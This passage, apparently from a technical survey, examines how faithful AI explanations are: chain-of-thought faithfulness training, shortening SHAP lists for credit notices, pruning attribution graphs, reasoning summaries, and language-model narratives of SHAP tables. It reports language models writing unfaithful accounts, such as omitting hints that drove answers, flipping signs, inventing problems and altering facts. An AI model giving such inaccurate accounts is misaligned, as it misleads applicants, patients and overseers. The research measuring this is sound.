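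DPO improved the score on the test used in training in 29 of 30 cases across three models and two datasets. Scores on other tests improved less reliably. When Sun and colleagues trained on one of the four editing tests, with DPO or with a simpler method that only imitates the best chain, scores on the other three improved in 96 of 144 comparisons (67%). Some scores fell sharply. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, DPO on the cutting test raised the score on that test from 0.026 to 0.081 but lowered the score on the inserted-mistakes test from 0.132 to 0.060.

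Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to edits may also react to edits that preserve the meaning. Adding together the weight changes from two trained models gave a similar result. One combination raised Llama's score on the cutting test from 0.12 to 0.38, but its answers also shifted more after a paraphrase. This fits the idea that the models had partly learned to react to any change in the text, which wouldn't by itself make their chain of thought more faithful.

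Sun and colleagues recommend training on the forgetting test because it improved other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, or 85%. That figure is hard to compare with the 67% for the editing tests because it includes the sixth test, which improved under almost any training, and omits one version of Llama whose scores fell on all four editing tests. Counting only the editing tests and including that model gives 36 of 48, or 75%, a much smaller advantage. The forgetting test also takes about 20 minutes per example on one processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting the text short.

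All of these tests measure whether a chain of thought is connected to the answer. A connected chain of thought can still omit what prompted the answer, as in the earlier example of the professor's hint. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend on how testers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint, so their experiments do not show whether this training makes models more likely to disclose one.

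## Shortening explanations

Even after selection or training, an explanation is often too long to use, so people keep only the parts that seem most important. The shortened version can mislead by leaving things out, even if every remaining statement is correct.

### Keeping the top k features

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants for risk, with higher scores meaning higher risk. The base score is 0.30, and one applicant scores 0.72. Missed payments contribute +0.20, debt +0.15, a recent job change +0.12, savings −0.10 and a short credit history +0.05. The lender reports only the k contributions with the largest absolute values.

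| k | Score implied by the listed factors | Net contribution hidden | Absolute contribution hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.22 | 0.42 of 0.62 (68%) |
| 2 | 0.65 | +0.07 | 0.27 of 0.62 (44%) |
| 3 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.15 of 0.62 (24%) |
| 4 | 0.67 | +0.05 | 0.05 of 0.62 (8%) |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The two-factor list leaves out 0.27 of the 0.62 in total absolute contributions. The two factors still seem to account for almost the whole score, because the omitted contributions partly cancel and add up to only +0.07. One of the omitted factors is savings, the only factor that lowered the risk, so the applicant would conclude that nothing in the application had helped. Adding a third factor doesn't correct this impression, and it makes the implied score too high.

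If the lender ranked the factors by signed contribution, savings would come last. A list of the first four would still leave out savings and would imply a score of 0.82. A better four-line version would list missed payments, debt and savings, then combine everything else as +0.17, for a total of 0.72.

### Correlated features and interactions

Which factors remain in a top-k explanation also depends on how many columns the data use for each of the applicant's circumstances. Suppose the lender records missed payments in two columns, one for the past year and one for the past two years, and the model relies on them equally. Each column now gets +0.10, whereas a single column got +0.20. The top two factors become debt and the job change, and the explanation omits missed payments even though together they still have the largest influence on the score.

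This can happen even when the model uses only one of the columns, because some versions of SHAP divide the credit equally between a feature the model uses and an exact copy that it doesn't use.

The lender can avoid the problem by treating related features as one factor, but the explanation then becomes less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of features about revolving credit, such as credit cards. If the group makes a large contribution, the reader can't tell whether the applicant has a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit.

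Interactions cause a different problem, because the effect of correcting two factors together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Shanklin and colleagues' earlier credit example, a short history and heavy credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present, while a delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The table compares four possible notices with two reasons each.

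| Reasons listed | Mean Shapley value | Fall in log-odds after correcting both |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and heavy credit use | 2.5 | 7 |
| Inquiries and heavy credit use | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| Short history and heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |

The pair with the highest Shapley values is not the pair whose correction would help most. Ranking the factors by removing them one at a time gives an even worse result. This method assigns 4 to the short history and 4 to heavy credit use, so it lists both, even though correcting either one removes their whole joint effect.

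The last column shows the comprehensiveness of each pair, so the lender could compare pairs instead of ranking single factors. To choose four reasons from 20 factors, it would have to check 4,845 combinations, which is feasible for a typical credit model.

### Notices of credit refusal

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give notices stating the principal reasons for refusing credit, which are short lists of this kind. A notice need not explain how or why each reason counted against the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes a limit of four reasons. Lenders may not omit any principal reason, so on that reading they can comply fully only if no refusal has more than four.

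Lenders must still send the notices despite recent changes in policy. Shanklin and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, published guidance in 2022 confirming that the requirement applied fully to complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it narrowed the accompanying discrimination rules.

Lenders don't have to use any particular method to choose the reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples of how a lender may do it, which are to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

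Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for more complex models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that the lender could name in a notice.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value on the log-odds scale, using the reference profile to fill in missing factors. This is its baseline Shapley value, or B-Shap.
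4. List the k factors with the largest values.

With six factors, the calculation needs only 64 runs of the model for each reference profile.

Choosing the k factors with the largest B-Shap values is the same as choosing the notice with the highest mean B-Shap contribution. Shanklin and colleagues proved that ranking notices by this mean also matches ranking them by a version of the faithfulness correlation test. The tester replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and checks whether the score falls further when a group contains more of the listed reasons. Groups of one factor, or of all but one, get the most weight. Writing the method as a test exposed its assumptions, and Shanklin and colleagues examined two of them.

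There are good grounds for using a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because it suits the purpose of the notice and matches one of the official examples. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated it with a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

The choice of reference can change which reasons an explanation lists. Suppose each missed payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and each 10 percentage points of debt relative to income adds 0.6. An applicant has two missed payments and debts worth 45% of income. If the reference is someone who barely qualified, with no missed payments and debts of 40%, missed payments contribute 1.0 and debt 0.3. If the reference is a strong applicant whose debts are 15% of income, debt contributes 1.8 and becomes the main reason.

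Shanklin and colleagues did not settle how to treat interactions. One reason to use B-Shap is that it divides a joint effect between two factors, which avoids counting it twice. But the law does not require lenders to divide up responsibility for a score, and applicants benefit most from learning which errors and weaknesses would make a large difference if corrected.

However, this objection does not provide a better rule. Suppose a penalty applies if an applicant has either a short history or heavy credit use, and this applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so removing the factors one at a time gives each a score of zero. A notice based on that ranking would omit the penalty, however large.

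Treating interacting factors as a single reason would solve both cases. "Short credit history combined with heavy credit use" would have a B-Shap value of 4 and come first on the list. But lenders would then need a rule for grouping factors, since they could otherwise move a reason up or down the list by combining or splitting factors.

### Pruning attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computed one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build one. They replace parts of the model with a network trained to imitate those parts using more interpretable units, called features. Each active feature and each word of the prompt becomes a node, and each edge represents the direct effect of one node on another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph.

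They first rescale the absolute strengths of the edges entering each node so that these add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled strengths, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The pruning method keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%. Because it uses absolute strengths, a feature that pushed against the output can survive, as savings could in the loan example. These settings typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

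Ameisen and colleagues measure this loss with a completeness score. It is roughly the share of the influence on important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from pruned nodes or from activity the imitation failed to reproduce. They report that pruning can usually remove nine-tenths of the nodes while lowering completeness by only 20%. The table shows four versions of the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym.

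| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls faster as the graph shrinks. Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers it by 0.04. Removing 28 nodes, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Ameisen and colleagues describe their default thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep the important paths in a graph of manageable size.

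Completeness measures how much of the graph's influence remains, but the graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original model. A high completeness score is therefore only indirect evidence that a pruned graph is faithful. To check how well the graph matches the original model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in that model and measured the effects on later features. The correlation between these effects and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts.

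The published diagrams are often shorter still. Ameisen and colleagues combine similar features and show only what they consider the most noteworthy parts of the pruned graph. They leave out some necessary but "boring" features, such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a familiar name suppresses features that would otherwise lead the model to say it cannot answer.

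A very small graph can reproduce a model's output without explaining most of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model into components differently and examines why it predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". One graph has 150 components. Another has only six but still recovers the prediction, even when "lady" replaces "princess". However, the six-component graph failed an adversarial test, which looks for settings of the excluded components that disrupt the prediction. The paper concludes that this graph is nowhere near a full account and that all 150 components probably play some part. Even a 160-component graph for "The prince lost his crown" was incomplete, since the same kind of test lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383.

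### Summaries of reasoning

Developers of language models now often show a summary instead of the chain of thought. Anthropic's practice has changed since 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide. The system card released with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a document describing the models' testing and safety, stated that a smaller model summarised only the longer chains of thought. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the card's estimate that this happened in about 5% of cases.

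Anthropic no longer returns the raw text, and the amount of detail depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models still show a summary by default, with more detail in the first few lines.

OpenAI, like Google, provides summaries of a model's reasoning only on request. Some OpenAI models offer a "concise" summary, while others offer a "detailed" one. The original reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI says it withholds the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for safety reasons.

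Anthropic's guide says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but it cites no test of this. Outside researchers can easily compare a summary with the original only for models whose full reasoning is visible.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports one such comparison, using DeepSeek-R1. High-school graduates judged whether R1's answers to difficult maths and science questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw R1's full reasoning, and another group of 25 saw a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini.

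People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 56.2% for people who saw the summary. With about 200 judgements in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the correct answers (75% against 66%), but also slightly more of the wrong ones (54% against 51%).

The experiment tested whether readers could spot wrong answers, not whether the summaries were faithful. A summary could help readers spot errors while omitting the cue that led R1 to its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) comes closer to measuring this kind of omission. It compares open models' reasoning with their visible answers after a misleading hint. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not. For two of the models, the figure was over 90%, although some of one model's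 answers were cut off.

Neither study scores a summary and its original on the same test of faithfulness. The visible answers were not summaries, so summaries may omit hints more or less often than those answers did. A summary could still be less faithful than its original. For example, a model might write several pages of algebra and mention only once that it chose C because a professor had suggested it. A summariser that kept the main steps of the algebra could drop that sentence, and the summary would then fail a hint test that the original had passed.

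### What readers can use

Explanations are worth shortening because they do little good if readers cannot understand them. Ameisen and colleagues found that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too much to interpret all at once. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies similar pruning to an image generator and describes the results as small and interpretable, although the median graph still had 310 nodes for features on the image side of the model and 493 for those on the text side.

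Long chains of thought are also hard to follow. *ReTrace* (2025) compares the raw text of a model's reasoning with two interactive diagrams of it. Participants who used the raw text misjudged the share of the reasoning devoted to checking by a median of 14.6 percentage points. With either diagram, the median error was 0.3 points. Participants also described the model's strategy better with the diagrams, scoring a median of 1.5 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.0 for the raw text.

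Participants who used these diagrams could still read every step. Some of the benefits of a shorter explanation may therefore come from organising it better, which does not require leaving anything out.

Readers' judgements of helpfulness are a poor guide to which parts of an explanation to keep. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full chains of thought and 64% of the summaries. The figure was highest, at 83%, for arguments that could not have been part of R1's computation, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them afterwards to support the answer.

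Another group saw arguments both for and against R1's answer and accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2%. The sample was small, and the arguments were about whether the answer was right, not what caused R1 to give it. Still, the result is a reason to keep the strongest opposing factor in a short explanation, even if it would not otherwise make the top k.

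## Turning numerical explanations into prose

Most loan applicants would not know what to make of a SHAP value of +0.20, even in a list of only three or four. Developers therefore use language models to rewrite tables of SHAP values as a few paragraphs of ordinary English, known as a narrative. Readers tend to prefer narratives to charts. However, the surveys that found this did not examine whether the narratives were faithful, according to Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*

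To produce a narrative, software ranks the features by the absolute size of their SHAP values and keeps the top few. It puts these in a prompt with the person's details, averages for comparison, the model's prediction and writing rules. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked for at most 250 words addressed to the applicant, with no SHAP numbers and with advice on what to do next. According to one narrative, the length of the loan had counted most against the applicant, because they had asked for 48 months and approved applicants averaged about 18.

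Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also had the language model suggest why each feature might matter. A narrative might say that missed payments suggest difficulty managing money. The SHAP table doesn't include such reasons, so they come from the language model's general knowledge. The researchers tried to detect unreasonable suggestions by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 suggestions that they deliberately made less reasonable. But it did not rise consistently when language models wrote narratives from falsified tables, probably because the models wrote plausible justifications for the false entries.

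### The two links

A narrative is faithful to the model only if it matches the table and the table matches the model.

As the previous section noted, some versions of SHAP give two duplicate features equal credit even when the model uses only one of them. If a lender's model used only missed payments, the table might still give equal credit to a credit rating that perfectly tracked them. A language model could then write, "Your missed payments and your low credit rating contributed equally to our decision." An applicant who spent months improving their rating would get the same score as before, because the lender's model never used it. Comparing the narrative with the table would not reveal this error, because the two match.

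### Reading the narrative back

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues check the first link with a second language model, which reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values. For each feature, it extracts the rank, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and the feature's actual value, if the narrative gives one. A simple program compares these with the original table and calculates a separate accuracy for each:

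Accuracy = number of correct items / number of items the narrative states

Suppose the table lists a recent job change (+22), two missed payments (+20) and debt of 45% of income (+15). The narrative reads, "Your two missed payments mattered most, followed by your recent job change. Your level of debt counted slightly in your favour." The rank accuracy is one in three, because swapping two features counts as two errors. The sign accuracy is two in three, because the effect of debt is reversed. The value accuracy is 100%, because the values in the narrative are correct and the missing debt figure isn't counted.

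To test the checker, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values in 60 tables and had a language model write narratives from them. The checker found errors in all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that the researchers had written, and 7 of those 8 contained mistakes or ambiguous wording.

When four language models put correct tables of feature importance into prose, they got at least 96% of signs and 82% of ranks right. The researchers then reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign in the tables. If the models had copied these false tables as accurately as the true ones, about 4% of the signs or fewer would have matched the originals, but 15% to 31% did, depending on the model. In data on students, the models most often restored the sign for classes failed in the past, where it is hard to explain why more failures would help.

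The models had evidently replaced some entries with more plausible ones, which happened to restore the correct sign in this experiment. But some prediction models do use a feature in an unexpected way, and a narrative that "corrects" this hides what an auditor or applicant most needs to see.

### Repeated correction

A developer can use the same check to correct narratives before anyone reads them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which one language model agent extracts the ranks, signs and values, a program compares them with the table, and another agent rewrites the narrative. The process repeats until it reaches a set limit or the check finds no errors.

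They tried three main versions. The first gives the writer only the features with errors and the type of each error. The second adds instructions for fixing them. The third also includes an agent that suggests ways to make the text flow better. All three started with the same 100 narratives, drawn from five datasets. In its first check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found at least one error in 30 of them. The table shows how many still had errors after two rounds of revision.

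| Model used for every agent | Errors reported | Instructions added | Instructions and style advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

In the best case, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Claude and GPT-5 did best when given only a list of errors, while the other models needed instructions. Style advice undid most of the gain. The agent giving it sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order of importance, or reversing an effect that seemed to contradict common sense.

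The drop from 30 to 3 probably overstates what a developer would gain. He and Martens deliberately started with the worst of four sets of narratives, written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. The same model guided the revisions and judged the results, so any error it missed counted as a success. The researchers examined the narratives that still failed and found that some were arguably faithful but too vague for the checker to rank the features. They did not look for errors in the narratives that passed, relying instead on the earlier test in which the checker caught all 60 faulty narratives. Those faults came from shuffling a whole table, which creates much more obvious errors than a single misleading adverb.

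### Errors that affect some groups more than others

Van den Bulck and colleagues studied who receives the faulty narratives. They trained models on data about credit applicants in Germany, employees in Saudi Arabia, secondary-school students in Portugal and law students in the United States. For each dataset, they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and had five language models explain the decision, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes. The prediction models did not use sex, age, race or health, and the researchers stated this in the prompts. The table gives the percentage of signs each language model got right in each dataset, with overall figures for ranks and values.

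| Language model | Credit: signs | Employment: signs | School: signs | Law: signs | All: signs | All: ranks | All: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Mistral Large | 81.0 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 95.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 92.8 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 92.9 |
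| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 95.5 |

Most sign errors (86%) presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude.

Some of these errors came from the language model's priors. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, justifying this by linking longer experience to stability and commitment. The error affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

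GPT-4o mini made a similar error with the German credit data, where it tended to name the applicant's checking account as the most important factor whatever the table showed. The checking account was the top factor for 57% of men but only 38% of women, so the model named the top factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women. The size of this gap is uncertain because the comparison included only 60 men and 40 women, and the difference was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04).

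Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only the group label in some prompts to test whether the language models were responding to the group or to the other details. When they relabelled young employees as older, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the top feature's sign hardly changed (34% before, 32% after). The model was applying the same mistaken rule to everyone, and that rule fit young people's records worse. Removing age or sex from the prompt would not fix this kind of error.

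Other errors occurred when the table contained no reason for the decision. For a third of the students, all three top features lowered the predicted risk of failing. These students could still be assigned remedial classes because the researchers set the threshold at a predicted risk of only 10%, and 100 of the 130 students in the test data were above it. An accurate narrative could have explained that their records were in their favour but the threshold was very low. Instead, the two Mistral models often invented a problem, writing "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" for some students who had never failed a class.

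GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. For employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. It made this kind of substitution in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the employee's sex, age and health, and in 20 when those details were left out. The study does not explain the difference.

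Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in faithfulness, but the group label affected what they wrote. With the law school data, 38% of Claude's narratives for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10%. The disclaimer was true, but it took up some of the 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt gave their race, and 28.0% when it did not.

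Only the two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups on any measure when the group labels were removed. GPT-4o mini, which produced many of the largest gaps, was released in 2024, and newer models may well make fewer of these errors. But a lender that runs a small model on its own computers to protect applicants' data could still have this problem.

### What coverage misses

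A narrative can score highly and still contain errors like these. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The system gives a language model the SHAP values, the patient's notes, a medical terminology and a set of clinical guidelines. The resulting narratives scored 0.807 on "human-aligned" criteria, compared with 0.558 for a plain-text version of the SHAP values.

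No people took part in this evaluation. Another language model gave the ratings, and the overall scores are averages of these four:

| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The narratives' advantage comes almost entirely from the last three criteria. Faithfulness accounts for only 0.002 of the 0.249 difference between the averages.

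Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the narratives covered 94.2% of the SHAP mass. To calculate this, they add up the absolute SHAP values of the features that a narrative mentions and divide by the total for all the features it should mention. Coverage measures omissions, but a feature counts as covered even if the narrative gets its direction, value or importance wrong. In the previous section's loan example, a narrative that mentioned every factor except the short credit history would cover 0.57 of 0.62, or 92%. It would still cover 92% if it wrongly described the applicant's savings as raising the risk.

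On a stricter measure, which requires the name, value and direction to be right, the narratives scored 0.718. This measure does not penalise additions either, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the language model introduced outside information despite explicit rules against it. The prediction model also received 32 numbers that encode how the patient's diagnoses relate to one another, but both measures exclude them because they have no clear meaning in words. The figures are averages over 30 runs with the same patient data, so they are weak evidence about narratives for other patients.

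### Checking claims against the model

All the checks so far compare the narrative with the table or with a language model's assessment. A developer can instead test each claim on the prediction model itself, without relying on the table. In the earlier example, changing the applicant's credit rating and rerunning the lender's model would show that the rating had no effect.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, applied this idea to patients who had not had every test. The model estimates whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. When a test result is missing, the software usually fills in a substitute, such as the average, and the attribution method assigns attribution to it like any other input. Across five ways of handling missing results, tests the patient never had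 received 12% to 23% of the total attribution. The substitute may have changed the prediction, so the attributions can correctly describe the model's calculation, but a doctor who reads that a brain scan lowered the risk will assume that the patient had a scan.

These misleading table entries affected the narratives. Some stated that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from the substitute for the missing scan. When a table gave more attribution to missing tests, the narratives cited those tests as evidence more often and were less often right about whether a missing test would change the prediction.

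Kamalov could check claims that a missing test result would matter because the 307 patients in the main study had complete records. He hid some of their results, had language models write narratives, then restored each hidden result and ran the risk model again. A claim counted as correct if restoring the result changed the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points. In the most demanding version, a program checked the claims and returned the false ones to the language model with reasons, for up to three rounds. The table shows results for three small Qwen models combined and for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

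| Prompt | Qwen: missing tests acknowledged | Qwen: directions correct | Qwen: claims about missing tests correct | Claude: claims about missing tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not say that tests are missing | 48% | 87% | 39% | 17% |
| Names the missing tests | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Adds a fixed template | 85% | 86% | 41% | 82% |
| Adds claim checking | 84% | 88% | 69% | 99.9% |

Claim checking greatly improved the statements about missing tests, but a clinic could not repeat this procedure. The program could determine whether a scan would change the prediction only because Kamalov already had the scan. For a patient who has not had one, a clinic could at best estimate this from similar patients.

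Checking did not improve the claims about direction, such as whether a memory score raised or lowered the risk. The program compared the claims it recognised with the attribution table, but it missed most of them. In a sample of Qwen's narratives, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a more capable language model found 8,615 about direction alone. The share of narratives with at least one direction error fell from 57% to 42%, but only because the checked narratives were shorter and made fewer claims. Claude's direction claims had little room for improvement, since at least 99.9% were correct with every prompt.

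*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being explained to test a wider range of claims. Its method, FAX, has a language model draft an explanation using SHAP and other tools, then split the draft into claims. FAX tests doubtful claims mainly by state editing, which means changing the explained model's input and rerunning it. It then keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies those that remain uncertain.

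FAX was tried on three programs trained to pursue different goals in Crafter, a survival game. In one example, according to a draft explanation, a program had made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX could test this by removing the iron from the scene and checking whether the program still made the pickaxe.

Another language model scored each explanation by using it to predict what the program would do in five edited scenes. Its predictions were right 46% of the time with explanations from FAX, 20% with those from the best alternative, and 17% with those from FAX without checking. When the model that wrote the explanation reflected on its draft and rewrote it without any tests, the figure was 18%, so the improvement came from running the tests and not from the extra round of writing.

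The score may favour FAX, however, because both the checking and the scoring use state editing, and the scoring model bases its five scenes on the explanation's claims. If an explanation includes the result of one edit, the result of a similar edit is easy to predict. In a separate experiment with tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such adjustment for Crafter.

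That experiment used data on diabetes, credit and reoffending, which is closer to the loan example, and FAX did no better than simpler methods. It scored 0.70, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The same system without checking scored 0.71, and a language model with no access to the prediction model scored 0.74, presumably because it could predict how a typical model would treat such familiar data. Kim and colleagues then retrained each model without its most important feature, which made general knowledge less useful. FAX scored 0.71 on these models, while the language model without access fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). Checking claims against the model is therefore most useful when the model behaves in ways that a language model would not predict.

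State editing can also cause a checker to reject a true claim. In the earlier example, either a short credit history or heavy credit use triggers a penalty, so correcting only one does not help an applicant who has both. A checker that tested the claim about each factor separately could remove both claims, leaving the penalty out of the narrative. To avoid this, it would have to change both factors together before rejecting either claim.

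## Measuring how much selection or editing has distorted an explanation

A check on a finished explanation can find errors in it, but cannot show whether an editor introduced them or copied them from the original. To measure distortion, a tester has to score the explanation before and after the change, using the same model, inputs and faithfulness test. If F is the score on that test, with higher scores for more faithful explanations, then:

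Distortion = average over cases of [F(after) − F(before)]

A negative value means selection or editing made the explanations less faithful. For editing, "before" is the original text. For selection, it is a candidate drawn at random, since that is what the reader would have seen without selection. The formula does not cover the choice of a model, which does not necessarily make an explanation less faithful.

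### A worked example

Suppose a lender's language model explains its decisions and an editor cuts each explanation to half its length. A tester runs a prediction test on 200 cases. In each case, an observer sees the model's decision on one applicant and predicts its decision on a similar one. A different observer makes each prediction, so nobody who reads an edited explanation has already seen the original.

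| What the observer sees besides the decision | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 60% |
| Original explanation | 150 | 75% |
| Edited explanation | 136 | 68% |
| Original cut at random to the same length | 140 | 70% |

The original explanations raised accuracy by 15 points and the edited ones by 8, so the distortion is −7 points. The normalised gain (NSG) falls from 37.5% to 20%. Testers should always report the loss in points, because the share of the benefit lost can be unstable when the original benefit is small. If the original explanations had raised accuracy by only one point, a single extra wrong prediction would have removed half the benefit.

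To check whether the 7 points could be due to chance, the tester can use a bootstrap. The tester draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculates the distortion, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Each case's two scores must stay together, and if several cases involve the same applicant, the tester should draw applicants instead of cases.

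Suppose editing turned 24 correct predictions into wrong ones and 10 wrong ones into correct ones. The interval runs from about −12.5 to −1.5 points, so the loss is probably real. If the tester had used a different set of 200 cases for each version, the interval would have run from about −16 to +2. Pairing narrows it because the other 166 predictions were either right with both versions or wrong with both.

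The random cut shows how much of the loss comes from shortening alone. Halving the explanations at random lost 5 points and the editor's version lost 7, so in this sample the editor did worse than random cutting. But the difference is only four cases. If predictions changed about as often between these two versions, the tester would need roughly 1,600 cases to rule out luck.

The choice of similar applicants also affects the measurement. Mayne and colleagues warn against cases that test outside knowledge, using an example from earlier work. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the observer must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help the observer estimate the weight of a dollar bill, so cases like this would make any distortion look smaller than it is.

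An average can also hide a large loss for one group. An average loss of 7 points could be 1 point for the men in the sample and 13 for an equal number of women. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) use the term "homogeneity" for whether a property such as faithfulness is the same across groups. Testers can check homogeneity by calculating the distortion for each group.

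### Controls

A randomly chosen candidate is the control for selection. Suppose the lender samples ten explanations of each decision, reports the one a reward model scores highest, and finds that it raises the observer's accuracy to 75%. If a random candidate also raises accuracy to 75%, selection did not improve accuracy. Without this control, the lender could wrongly credit the reward model for the improvement.

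Scoring a paraphrase of the original explanation shows whether the test responds to wording. If a paraphrase that kept every claim scored 71%, more than half of the editor's 7-point loss could come from the new wording rather than the missing content.

The tester also needs a faithfulness test that wasn't used in the selection, because an explanation can score well on one test without being more faithful. Sun and colleagues found that training on one test sometimes lowered scores on others. They stress that no test is a gold standard and that they measured agreement between tests, not validity. A gain on a second test is therefore stronger evidence when that test works differently from the first, because two tests that both reward any reaction to edited text could easily share a fault.

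Testing an explanation on new inputs reveals whether luck raised its original score, as random error does when the highest-scoring candidate is selected. An editor who adjusted the instructions until they worked on 200 cases may also do worse on the next 200.

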